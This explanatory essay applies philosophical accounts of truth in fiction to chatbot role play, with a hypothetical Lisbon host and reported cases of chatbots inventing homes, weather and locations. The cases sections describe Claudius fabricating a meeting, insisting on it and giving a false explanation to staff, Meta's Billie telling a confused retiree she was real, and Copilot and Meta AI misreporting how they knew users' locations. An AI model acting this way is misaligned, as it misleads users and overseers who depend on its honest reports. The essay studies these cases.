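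Some stories contradict themselves, so no possible world matches the whole text. Doyle put Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis divides such a text into consistent fragments. He first suggested counting only what is true in every fragment, but in 1983 he preferred to count whatever is true in at least one, because the stricter method loses things the author wrote explicitly. On the later method, it is true in the stories that Watson had a shoulder wound and true that he had a leg wound, but not true that he had both. The same method would suit a chatbot playing a host who supposedly has only one flat but places it in Lisbon in one message and in Porto in the next. It would be true in the story that her flat is in Lisbon and true that it is in Porto, but not true that it is in both.

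Haraldsen (2017) acknowledges in *The Truth about Sherlock Holmes* that possible-worlds theories of fiction have many critics, then defends one such theory. García-Carpintero argues in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that Lewis's version can withstand the usual objections if philosophers develop it along the lines of a game of make-believe.

### Whether the London of the stories is London

Futility Closet's *Truth and Fiction* (2014) presents a puzzle about real places in stories. Sherlock Holmes lived in London, yet it seems wrong to list him among the people who have lived there. Similarly, if Doyle had written a scene in which Holmes has tea with William Gladstone, the Victorian prime minister, it would seem right to say that Holmes had tea with Gladstone but wrong to say that Gladstone once had tea with Holmes.

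Lewis's addition of "In the story" resolves much of the puzzle. "In the story, Holmes has tea with Gladstone" and "In the story, Gladstone has tea with Holmes" are both true, and both become false without the first three words. Listeners probably supply those words when a sentence begins with Holmes, because he appears only in fiction, but not when it begins with Gladstone, because it then sounds like a claim about his life.

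Followers of the philosopher Alexius Meinong, as Jacquette explains, hold instead that people can refer to objects that don't exist and describe them truly, so Holmes really is a detective, though a nonexistent one. This view leaves open whether the stories take place in the real London, with an invented man added to its population in the fiction, or in an invented city that resembles London and has the same name.

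Readers use a map of the real London to work out how far Holmes is from Paddington. If they learn that Doyle misplaced a street, they usually say that he got London wrong, which makes sense only if he was writing about London. Treating his London as an invented city has the advantage that a street the real London never had would not count as a mistake, but we would then need a rule for copying the real map into the invented city.

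The real-city reading fits better for a chatbot playing Sofia, the Lisbon host. Her grandmother and her ten years in the neighbourhood are invented, and a guest can't check them against anything. But a guest who asks her the way to the castle will follow her directions through the real streets of Alfama. If she doesn't mention a closed road, the guest will end up at the barrier, even if everyone knows that Sofia is a character.

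### What would make the sentence wrong

Sentences that look almost the same can answer to different facts. The Holmes examples about rain in this table are invented.

| Use of the sentence | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report about the world | "It's raining in Baker Street", from a resident | Dry weather in Baker Street |
| Line inside a story | "It was raining in Baker Street", in Watson's narration | No weather record, though Watson may be wrong within the story |
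| Report of a story's contents | "In that story, it rains in Baker Street" | A text in which the street is dry |
| Remark about the story as a work | "Doyle invented Holmes" | Proof that another writer invented him |

Which use applies often depends on the occasion. According to *Telling the Tale* (2020), the right answer to whether Holmes lived on Baker Street is "true" in a general knowledge test, but it may be "No" when a naive tourist asks outside the Underground station, because the tourist thinks Holmes was a real man. Similarly, a guest who asks Sofia "Do you really live in Lisbon?" may have set up the role play for fun and want the next line of the story, or may be about to pay a deposit and want to know whether there is a host.

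Fiction writers use a lot of factual knowledge. To write a convincing July afternoon in Lisbon, a novelist needs to know about the heat, the hills and the trams, just as a guidebook writer does. Accurate detail therefore doesn't show that a passage is a report. Lewis also describes how people can learn from fiction if they and the author share an understanding that the story won't depart from what the author believes on general questions. A reader could then learn from a novel that Lisbon has dry summers. Lewis adds that the author may be mistaken or may exploit readers' trust, so readers can learn errors too. This shared understanding also rarely covers particulars such as today's weather, which a guest might ask Sofia about.

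### Role play without a script

Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles so that they can use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the chatbots' behaviour without crediting them with human minds. They warn that the comparison with an actor can mislead, because an actor learns a character's history before the performance. A language model is closer to an improviser, since it hasn't settled on that history in advance.

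At any point in a conversation, many different characters could have written the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues call this range a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over possible characters. Each sentence the model adds makes some characters less likely. Shanahan and colleagues think the character is as undecided as the secret object in their game of twenty questions. If nobody has given the character a home, she may not have one until she mentions it.

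They also note, as an exception, that a chatbot could write the object in a hidden note at the start of the game and consult it later. Many current models write out reasoning that users don't normally see, and an operator could keep such notes in the context. A character whose note reads "I live in Lisbon" would then name Lisbon every time the user regenerated the reply. Her home would be stable but still invented, because nobody would have checked the note against anything.

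Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the simulator from its simulacra, the characters that appear when it runs. The simulator is the language model together with the software that draws each token and displays the text. On this view, Sofia can believe, within the story, that she is in Lisbon, while the simulator has no beliefs. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view, on which the model resembles an operating system or a set of physical laws. On that view, the model isn't lying when a character lies, just as physics isn't lying when it governs a liar's vocal cords.

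Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting that marks a user's message. Instead of a poem, the model produced lines of technical formatting, as though the request were part of a programming notebook file. The simulator account would predict this, since nothing in the bare text indicated that a helpful assistant would reply.

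Another of their experiments is harder to fit into the account. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between an easy probability exercise and a program for poisoning a city's water supply, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message and supply the result. It wrote "heads", which meant the probability exercise, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pre-trained model behind it typically gave the two results about equal probability, as a neutral simulator of a fair coin should. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, though they also consider whether the model has acquired preferences of its own.

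Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models before post-training and said it was unclear how well their distinction would hold after it. The coin result supports that caution. A chatbot trained on millions of conversations may have habits, such as checking a tool before discussing the weather, that appear in whatever character it plays.

### How a character gets a home town

Suppose an operator writes only "You are Sofia, a friendly host who lets holiday flats in Portugal." The prompt doesn't name a town. Based on its training text, the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to Sofia being in Lisbon, 0.3 to Porto and 0.2 to Faro. The figures in this example are invented.

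The guest asks how Sofia's morning is going, and the model writes that a tram has just rattled past her window. Suppose such a remark has a probability of 0.6 from a Lisbon host, 0.3 from a Porto host and 0 from a Faro host. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each town:

P(town | tram) = P(town) × P(tram | town) / P(tram).

The products are 0.30 for Lisbon, 0.09 for Porto and 0 for Faro, which add up to 0.39. Lisbon's share is 0.30 / 0.39, or 77%, and Porto's is 23%. If the guest asks where Sofia lives, the model will probably write "Lisbon". That word then becomes part of the context, so later replies are likely to be consistent with it. They may mention fado music, a steep street and a sunny afternoon.

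The tram the model invented made Lisbon likely for Sofia, and nobody chose the city. A real guest's remark about hearing a tram would be evidence about the guest's surroundings, because something outside the conversation caused it, whereas the model's tram is evidence only about which story is under way. A model need not carry out this calculation explicitly, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it represents the possible characters internally.

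Training can also move a character in time. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to use archaic bird names, and that then gave the number of American states as 38. Their explanation is that the old names made a nineteenth-century speaker more likely, so the model answered the unrelated question about states as such a speaker would.

The usual Assistant is less vague than Sofia, because developers train it to call itself an AI. Shanahan and colleagues reason that a chatbot whose prompt and training text accurately describe it as a language model won't play a human or any other character with a body. But Marks and colleagues cite chatbots that claimed to own a laptop or wear a blazer, so an accurate description doesn't always stop a chatbot from speaking as if it had a body.

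*LLMs roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes part of the gap to developers, claiming that the major labs other than Anthropic make essentially no effort to turn the Assistant into a coherent character. The claim is sweeping, and the quality of a character is weak evidence of how much effort went into it. Still, an instruction to be warm and chatty can conflict with the fact that the Assistant has no morning to chat about. A developer could add to the instruction that the Assistant has no surroundings unless the context describes some, and train it on friendly conversations in which it doesn't make any up.

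But a better description can't supply missing facts. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. A model writing a perfectly reliable weather presenter also lacks the facts if it has no report from Lisbon. It can have her avoid the subject, or it can make something up.

### Pretence without a pretender

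Pretending normally requires an intention. Children who play ship in a cardboard box know it's a box, and they intend each other to treat it as a ship. If a model has no intentions, it can't pretend in this sense. Shanahan and colleagues largely accept that it can't, since they hold that chatbots have no literal beliefs or intentions. They use "role play" to describe how the text behaves, which doesn't require a performer behind the role.

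The operator who writes the Sofia prompt may supply the intention to make believe, much as a puppeteer pretends with a puppet that pretends nothing. That intention covers Sofia's home if the operator chose it. But when an ordinary assistant mentions a sunny afternoon in Lisbon and nobody asked it to play anyone, no person decided on that detail. A philosopher who ties fiction to intention would then have to call it an unfounded statement, or perhaps no statement at all.

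Lewis's game also needs an audience that joins in the pretense. A guest who knows Sofia is a character can pretend to learn that it's sunny, but one who thinks she is a human host will believe it and may pack for it. The operator has then produced something closer to a deception than to a novel, whatever is happening inside the model.

Nested roles raise a problem for Lewis. He discusses a comic song in which the singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts more and more wildly until he claims to be the duke of everything. In the fiction, Dave is lying, and Lewis couldn't say how pretending to be a lying Dave differs from pretending to be a truthful one. When an operator asks a chatbot to play Sofia, it is similarly unclear whether the Assistant is pretending to be Sofia or Sofia has replaced the Assistant. Marks and colleagues allow for both, since they think one persona may act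 another.

The difference could affect how the model responds when a guest writes, "Please stop, I need to know whether the coast road has flooded." If the Assistant is still playing Sofia, it might step out of character to reply. If Sofia has replaced the Assistant, the model may continue with a story about her cousin's fishing boat.

### Indifference to truth

Some critics prefer the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. A chatbot that states Lisbon's weather without any information about it is like someone who talks confidently about a film they haven't seen.

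Shanahan and colleagues come close to this account without using the word. They distinguish three ways people say false things: honest error, deliberate deception and making things up. They think only making things up applies literally to a chatbot, and they call it a natural mode for a model that hasn't had further training. A chatbot can still play a character who makes honest mistakes or deceives.

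They propose to tell these cases apart by regenerating replies. Inventions should vary widely, while honest errors should stay much the same because the wrong information is in the weights. An out-of-date answer about the football World Cup fits the pattern for honest errors well. But by this test, a model that writes "sunny" for Lisbon in July every time, based only on the climate, would also look like an honest speaker with a mistaken belief about today's weather.

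A deceptive character needs a different test, because its answers may be stable as well. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a car dealer that misleads each buyer about whatever that buyer doesn't know. An operator eager for bookings could give Sofia a weather service and tell her to keep guests cheerful. She might then report sunshine to a guest in Oslo but admit it is raining to a guest in Alfama who has just complained of wet shoes. Posing as each guest in turn and asking her the same question would expose the pattern.

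Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, involves an attitude of indifference to the truth, and a program may have no attitudes. A thermometer doesn't care about the truth either, but nobody calls its reading bullshit, because the reading depends on the temperature. If indifference means that the truth doesn't affect the output, then a chatbot with no weather data is indifferent, but the same chatbot stops being so once it reliably follows a weather service. A critic could reply that the model produces likely text in both cases, and that the weather report merely happens to make the true answer likely. Whether that objection holds depends on what the model does when the true answer is an unlikely one.

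### Training a truthful character

Developers try to train the Assistant to be accurate, which may make its speech less like fiction. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest why such training could work. Internet text comes from many sources, and some of them are right about most subjects. If these reliable sources also share other features, such as a formal style, a model can group them into a truthful persona. Further training then only has to make the model write as that persona, rather than teach it the correct answer to every question.

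Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained it on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts, so the model couldn't simply reuse the training answers. An automatic judge rated 39% of the model's answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Training on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. When the researchers judged the answers themselves, the figures were 32%, 58% and 7%.

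Practice at answering questions doesn't seem to explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on ordinary trivia and on questions from a search engine, and its scores with the automatic judge were 24% and 38% respectively, no better than before. They admit that some of the gain may come from a more superficial habit of answering "no", which is often right because many of the test questions contain a false assumption.

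To test whether the training text matters, researchers trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic. Each invented symbol had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, while some speakers used it for subtraction. In one version of the training text, certain speakers were reliable about nearly every symbol, while in another, each speaker was reliable about a different set. The researchers then tested the model's answers for a speaker on a symbol it had never seen that speaker use. When the training text included a group of generally reliable speakers, the model used the symbol's true meaning for truthful speakers and its false meaning for untruthful ones. Without that group, it showed no clear pattern. In the version with the group, both the true and the false answer could be read from the model's internal activations, whichever speaker was answering.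 This suggests that the model computed both answers and then selected the one that fit the speaker.

This helps to explain how a model can play a reliable assistant in one conversation and a gullible character in the next, but it doesn't show that such an assistant would stop inventing weather. Joshi and colleagues studied only falsehoods with some support in the training text, and deliberately left out hallucinations that a model fabricates itself. A model may have read the correct facts about blood types many times, but it hasn't read whether it is raining this afternoon, and picking the right speaker can't supply that information. At best, the model could learn that a truthful speaker in its position would admit to not knowing, which these experiments didn't test.

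### What each account predicts about the weather

The accounts differ most clearly when the real weather is unusual. The following table compares two cases in which a user asks a chatbot about Lisbon on a July afternoon. In one, the chatbot has no weather data, and in the other, a working weather service reports heavy rain.

| Account | Without weather data | When the service reports heavy rain |
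|---|---|---|
| Role play | Whatever suits the character, with details that vary unless the text has fixed them | Rain if the character would consult the service, and otherwise weather that suits the scene |
| Indifference to truth | A confident and likely answer, such as "sunny" | Usually rain, because the report makes it likely, but with some pull back towards "sunny" |
| Truthful character | "I can't check", or a remark about the usual July climate | Rain, with the report as the reason |

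If the service reported sunshine, the right-hand column would be almost the same in every row, so an engineer who tested the chatbot only on typical summer days would learn very little. In the experiment by Monea and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo usually gave the familiar answer even when a paragraph in its context contradicted it. Those paragraphs were false, but the rain report is true, so a truthful character should reject the paragraphs and accept the report.

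The role-play account risks fitting any result. If the chatbot reports the rain, it was playing a careful assistant, and if it writes "sunny", it was playing a careless one. To test the account, a researcher has to specify the character beforehand. The researcher could give the same rain report to one chatbot told to act as a weather presenter and to another told to continue a novel set in a heatwave. The account predicts rain from the presenter and sunshine in the novel. But a truthful assistant could also write the sunny novel, because a user who asks for a story hasn't asked about the weather. Role play and truthfulness can lead to different answers when nobody has asked for a story and the character is merely cheerful. If role play is the whole explanation, a cheerful enough character might say it's sunny despite the rain report, whereas a truthful one would report the rain.

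Someone who thinks that pretence needs an intention and a willing audience can accept any of these predictions about the words and still disagree about whether to call them pretence. "It's sunny here in Lisbon" could be part of a game of make-believe for a guest who invented Sofia, but a false weather report for a guest who is deciding what to pack.

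## Cases from systems in use

Sofia, the Lisbon host, is an invented example, but real chatbots have described homes and clothes they don't have and journeys they never made. Others have named a user's town correctly and then denied knowing where the user was. Users and journalists reported most of these cases, and the chatbot companies reported a few.

One reliable transcript proves that a system can fail in a particular way. Collecting more transcripts doesn't show how often it fails, because people share strange replies and forget ordinary ones. Popular systems also have more chances to produce a strange reply. Suppose one chatbot invents a home for itself in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and has 10 million conversations a day, while another does so in 1 of every 100 and has 1,000 a day. The first invents 100 homes a day and the second only 10, although the second does so 1,000 times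 as often per conversation. Most of the cases below date from 2023 to 2025, and the companies may have replaced the models several times since.

### Claude's homes and travels

A Substack writer, guive, collected replies in which Claude models described lives of their own. In one, Claude agreed that a piece of writing was believable, speaking "as someone who has lived in San Francisco" and travelled through Arizona. In another, it warned a user about third-party electronics sellers in Thailand and said it lived there too. In other replies, the models referred to a Japanese wife and divorced parents.

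These details often support a piece of advice. The warning about electronics sellers may have been sound, but a user who believed it came from a fellow resident would have had a bad reason to trust it.

According to guive, the details fit together and suggest a well-travelled, college-educated professional from Berkeley, California. The model may have inferred this character from the style and values of its post-training data. A reader objected that Claude might instead be guessing that the user is such a person and adapting to match. In reply, guive accepted that this mirroring happens and probably affects invented autobiography more than questions about taste, but doubted that it explains everything.

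The Thailand reply looks like mirroring, since the conversation was about shopping in Thailand. But guive thought the speaker sounded like an expatriate, which would still fit the Berkeley character. In another case, Claude reportedly claimed to be Indian while giving fitness advice to an Indian user. Someone on Twitter cited this as evidence against the Berkeley account, but guive knew that the user lived in Berkeley and found the incident very hard to interpret.

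Most of the screenshots guive saw fitted the Berkeley character, even though many came from users in other places. This is only weak evidence against mirroring as the whole explanation, because guive saw only what people chose to post.

To separate the two explanations, guive gave Claude passages about different parts of the world and checked whether it claimed to have been there. Claude consistently responded to a scene set on the California coast just south of San Francisco with remarks such as "as someone who has spent a lot of time in this area". It never made such a claim about a passage describing a protected area in Mongolia. The test also included descriptions of the Florida Everglades from famous books, but Claude discussed the books' literary history instead.

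The results fit a character with a home in California, but the Californian scene came from a story guive had written, while the Mongolian passage came from a published travel book. People may mention personal memories more readily when giving feedback on a friend's story than when discussing a published book, and Claude may have picked up that habit. The Californian scene may also have revealed something about its author. A cleaner test would use one unpublished passage, change only the place names and scenery, and run each version in a fixed number of fresh conversations. guive's informal account doesn't give such a number.

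Even a neutral question contains clues about the user. When guive asked about favourite books in professional-sounding English, the answers suited the Berkeley character, but the same question in French produced a rather different list.

Mirroring also complicates the sensitivity test. If Claude tells users in Thailand that it lives in Thailand and users in Portugal that it lives in Portugal, its answers depend on where the users are. An engineer who compared Claude's claimed home with the user's country would get a high score, even though the claim would be false every time.

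### A shopkeeper at the Simpsons' address

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a much longer episode from 2025, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. Claudius could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

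The system prompt described Claudius as "a digital agent" and stated that people at Andon Labs could restock its vending machine. It also called Claudius the machine's owner and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Much of this would suit a human shopkeeper just as well.

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, but there was no such person. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it wrote that it had gone in person to sign the original contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the family in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

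Futurism quotes a message from one of Andon's founders, who told Claudius that it seemed to have hallucinated a phone call and that the company didn't even have a main office. Although the correct information was now in its context, Claudius insisted that it had visited the company's headquarters at Evergreen Terrace. The Simpsons live at that address in the fiction, but Claudius used it as the site of a real business meeting.

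The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. Claudius then tried to send many emails to the company's security team.

On 1 April, Claudius used the date to explain why it had claimed to be a person. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke was real. Claudius had the date right, but it explained a real malfunction as a staged one. After giving this explanation to employees, it stopped claiming to be a person.

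Parts of Claudius's surroundings were staged. The email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler without making this apparent to Claudius. Claudius had also discovered that it was talking to people through Slack, although its instructions specified email. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, so the deception is only one possible cause.

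The notes Claudius needed because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context may also have had an influence. If a model writes down an invented meeting and reads the note later, the note looks the same as a record of a real one. The invention could therefore persist long after the conversation that produced it, though Anthropic doesn't report that this happened here.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented on Venmo, a payment service. Few people would believe that a vending machine's software owns a blazer, but a customer has no obvious reason to doubt a payment address.

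### An invented address and a real visitor

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes how, in March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue acted on an address that a chatbot had invented. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, who had had a stroke years earlier and had recently become confused. He had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character created by Meta.

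The chatbot flirted with Bue and proposed a meeting. It wrote that it was a 20-minute drive away, "just across the river from you in Jersey". He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, and the chatbot assured him that she was. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a door code and an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York City. Bue packed a bag and hurried towards the train station in the dark. He fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

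The chatbot's messages mixed real geography with invention. New York is across the river from New Jersey, where Bue lived. The exchanges that Horwitz quotes don't show whether Bue had mentioned where he lived or Meta's software had supplied it. The driving time was unrealistic, because Piscataway is about 25 miles from Manhattan. The street address is one that sample forms often use as a placeholder, and the door code was a version of the character's name. The accurate reference to New Jersey may have made the rest easier to believe.

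Meta did give some signs that Billie was a program. A line at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under her name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name.

A user who understood these signs could have treated the conversation as a game. When Bue asked whether Billie was real, he was asking about the real world, because he was deciding whether to travel. The chatbot answered in character, and he had no way to ask outside the story. His daughter told Horwitz that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

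Meta's rules allowed the chatbot to answer in this way. Horwitz reports that the company's internal standards did not restrict chatbots from telling users the bots were real people or from suggesting meetings. The standards document also stated that Meta had no policy requiring information to be accurate. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic but declined to comment on Bue's death.

Four months after he died, Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. Someone who looked up the bar would have found it on a map, but would not have learned that nobody would be waiting there.

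### A correct town and a denial

In other cases a chatbot gets the location right and then denies knowing it. Carlson, who posts as vees, wrote a joking summary of a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot Copilot insisted that it didn't know his location, then gave him the weather in Parkville, Maryland, where he lives. When he asked where it got the town, Copilot replied that the town had been "randomly assigned" for a hypothetical situation.

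Parkville has about 30,000 residents, or roughly one in every 10,000 Americans. A chatbot that picked a random American's home town would match Carlson's about once in 10,000 attempts. With millions of users, some would get a match by luck, and they would be the ones who posted about it.

Someone who replied to vees had run a better test. Copilot wouldn't tell this user where they were, but when they asked for weather forecasts or nearby Starbucks branches, the answers matched the location of their VPN, first in Britain and then in Japan, though the user was nowhere near either. The test was small, but its results are hard to explain by chance and suggest that Copilot's answers depended on the connection's IP address.

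Copilot's first denial may still have been accurate. Several people who replied to Carlson suggested that the location came from the weather service or from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and not from the text the model had at the start. None claimed inside knowledge. The following table shows how such a system could work.

| Step | What the model's context contains | A true reply about the user's location |
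|---|---|---|
| The user asks "Where am I?" | The question | "I don't know" |
| The user asks for the weather, and the model requests a report without naming a town | The questions and the request | "I don't know" |
| The weather software finds a town from the internet address and returns a report | The report, headed "Parkville, Maryland" | "The weather report is for Parkville" |
| The user asks how the chatbot knew | The report, but no record of how the software chose the town | "The weather service supplied it, and I don't know how" |

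In this design, the software that runs the weather search has the user's internet address throughout, but the model receives only the search result. "I don't know where you are" is true at the first two steps and misleading afterwards. By the last step the model has the name of the town but no information about how the system got it, so it confabulates the explanation that the town was "randomly assigned".

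Other people in the thread got different explanations. Copilot gave a user in Galway, Ireland, the local weather, but when the user asked what data it had used, it said it had no specific information about their location. Another user opened Copilot in a private browser window and asked for their current location. Copilot gave it and said the user had supplied it in their first message. When asked what that message was, Copilot correctly quoted the question, which contained no location. The quotation depended on text in Copilot's context, and that same text contradicted its explanation.

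Meta's assistant gave a similar excuse. 80 Level reports that a Twitter user called Lew asked Meta AI for the nearest McDonald's and got the address of one right next to him. The chatbot then denied that it could know anyone's real-time location and called its answer a "coincidence" and a "lucky guess". Lew tried again with the doughnut chain Dunkin' and got much the same result.

Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, needs a different explanation because its context did contain the user's location. Fortune (2023) describes instructions for My AI that a user named An published in a blog post. The instructions included the user's city and local time, and told the model not to mention the location unless it was particularly relevant. When An asked whether it knew his location, My AI replied that it didn't have access to that information.

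The model could have replied that the app had given it the name of a city, since the quoted instruction doesn't require it to deny anything. It may have interpreted "do not mention" as an instruction to deny, or given a stock reply about privacy that it had learned in training. Asking the same question with and without a city in the system prompt would show whether the reply depended on that information.

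"I don't know where you are" is also ambiguous, because "I" could mean the model or the company that runs the chatbot. The company may know the user's location even when the model doesn't. Fortune points out that Snapchat knew the location of anyone who had location tracking switched on. A user worried about privacy usually wants to know what the company knows, so a more useful reply would say that the model hasn't received a location but other parts of the service may have one.

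### A location that arrives with the search results

ChatGPT's search feature is better evidence of how a location can reach a model. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, typed only "weather" and received a report for Half Moon Bay, California, although he hadn't explicitly given ChatGPT permission to use his location.

He then asked ChatGPT to repeat part of its system prompt. The text instructed the model to use its web tool for questions that depend on the user's location, such as weather, local businesses or events. According to OpenAI's help article at the time, the company might share its estimate of the user's general location with outside search providers, so they could return local results even when a request named no town. Willison notes that even if the model isn't given the location at first, it can often infer it from the text of those results. The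 location is then available for the rest of the conversation.

The order of the questions therefore matters. If a user asks "Where am I?" and then "What's the weather?", the model may deny knowing the location and then give a correct forecast for it. If the user asks about the weather first, the model may name the right town in both answers. The difference could come entirely from what the weather search added to the context.

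This account doesn't explain how ChatGPT gave Willison his correct current internet address when he asked for it. ChatGPT cited websites that display a visitor's address, but if it had visited them for him, they would have shown the address of its own data centre, so they couldn't have supplied the answer in the ordinary way. Another user, Dominik Peters, got ChatGPT to list details that it had apparently received in its system prompt, including the time, an internet address and a location in Nanterre, near Paris. Willison never established how ChatGPT got his address.

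Both findings rely partly on a chatbot's account of its own instructions. Willison trusted the text he obtained because, in his experience, models are very good at repeating earlier text from a conversation. One commenter on Carlson's post thought the "situational context" that Copilot had displayed was a hallucination. An observer can check a listed city or internet address against the facts, and a correct internet address is almost impossible to guess. The wording of an instruction is harder to check, because a model could surround a real city name with invented rules.

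### Wrong cities and wrong times

A system that receives location data can still report the weather for the wrong place. The Rabbit R1, a handheld AI device from 2024, first gave a Digital Trends reviewer the weather for his city in Michigan. Later that afternoon it showed a forecast for Edmonds, Washington, then returned to Michigan for a while before switching to Houston the next day. The reviewer couldn't set the location by hand and had to rely on the device's GPS, which often didn't work.

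These forecasts may have been accurate for Edmonds and Houston, like the VPN user's forecast for Japan. A test has to compare them with the weather where the user is, because comparing them with weather records for the cities they named would miss the problem.

The reviewer for Android Authority had a different experience with the same device, which told him that it didn't have his exact location but knew he was in Baltimore. Both statements can be true because a device can have a user's city without having the street. This could also explain some apparent denials by other chatbots, if the user asked about a location and the model answered about an exact address. It can't explain Copilot's claim that Parkville was random.

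The R1 had trouble with time as well. When a Digital Trends reviewer asked when the NFL Draft was, it gave the correct dates for the 2022 draft, and when the reviewer repeated the question, it gave those for 2023. The question was about the next draft, so answering it required today's date as well as a calendar of drafts. The changed answer suggests that nothing had set which year the device should treat as the present.

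Chatbots can also invent measurements of time. The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature* describes a video in which a TikTok creator called Husk asked ChatGPT to time his run. ChatGPT didn't have a timer, but after Husk had jogged for a few seconds, it told him that he had run for ten minutes and twelve seconds.

An app could supply the missing information by adding the time to each message. If Husk's two messages were stamped 3:10:05 and 3:10:12, the model could subtract and report seven seconds. A single timestamp at the start of the conversation, like the one in some system prompts, would give the model the date and perhaps the hour, but the model couldn't use it to time a run.

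## Experiments on what models say about their location and the weather

To measure how often chatbots invent a location or the weather, a researcher has to choose the conversations in advance and count the ordinary replies as well as the strange ones. The result still depends heavily on which conversations the researcher chooses.

### Invented pasts

In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) uses the term "self-confabulation" for a model's invention of its own past to deepen its rapport with a user. Chen's first attempt to measure this found almost none. The test messages encouraged the model to let the user rely on it, and a model can reassure a user who writes "I can't cope without you" without inventing a past.

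Chen then tried messages in which a user describes a real experience and asks the model to respond in kind. The model was a reasoning model, which writes a trace of working text before it replies. It invented a past in 39% of its traces and 36% of its replies. The inventions included pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood with a particular mother. Chen concludes from the similar rates that nothing was hidden in the traces. But the rates could be similar even if the inventions in the traces and replies came from different turns.

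The model might have been following a role in its prompt, so Chen repeated the test with a plain assistant prompt. The rate fell to 0.22, which suggests that the original prompt contributed, but a role can't be the whole explanation.

Chen also added an instruction that the model has no past, which cut the rate from 0.39 to 0.01. Any extra rule might make a model more careful, so Chen tested an unrelated rule as a placebo. The inventions continued, which shows that the content of the instruction mattered.

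The placebo doesn't show whether a general instruction to be honest would have worked. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) suggests that it would have been less effective. The study covers 19,200 responses from sixteen models whose weights are public. Some models that readily acknowledged being an AI under a neutral prompt did so much less often when the prompt gave them a profession. With a neurosurgeon persona, models disclosed that they were an AI substantially more often when given an instruction about describing themselves truthfully than when given a general instruction to be honest. One possible reason is that the general instruction makes only the character honest. A model playing Sofia, the invented Lisbon host, might then admit that her flat is noisy without disclosing that the flat doesn't exist.

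Chen's instruction also concerns the past, whereas "It's sunny here" is about the present. To prevent both kinds of invention, an operator would probably have to mention surroundings in the instruction too, which Chen didn't test.

Chen counts any first-person claim about the past as invented, reasoning that a model has no autobiography. Taken literally, this would include "I suggested calling your sister earlier", which is true if the model made that suggestion earlier in the conversation. The rates therefore depend partly on how such sentences were scored.

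None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Chen chose messages that invite a personal story, and the paper doesn't name the reasoning model or give the number of turns. The rate in a real product would depend on how often users send such messages. Suppose they make up 2% of the messages sent to a general chatbot, and the model invents a past in 22% of its replies to them and in none of its other replies. It would then invent a past in 0.02 × 0.22, or 0.44%, of all replies. On a companion app where 20% of messages invite a story, the same model would do so in 4.4% of replies. The 2% and 20% are made up for illustration.

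Tests that stop after one reply can also miss inventions. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had one model play the user in five-turn conversations with four chatbots from 2024. They began 960 conversations with each chatbot and counted 14 human-like behaviours. For nine of these, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange. In one sample conversation, a user anxious about parties asked how the chatbot dealt with uncomfortable situations. It replied that it steps outside if things get overwhelming, as though it had been at the party.

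Models were more likely to make a human-like claim after a reply that contained one, especially if the claim was about having a body or inner states. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a rare claim may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation, which would fit a model that continues whatever is in its context. But a user who keeps asking personal questions could produce the same sequence even if the earlier claim had no influence. Regenerating the next reply with the earlier claim edited out would distinguish between these explanations.

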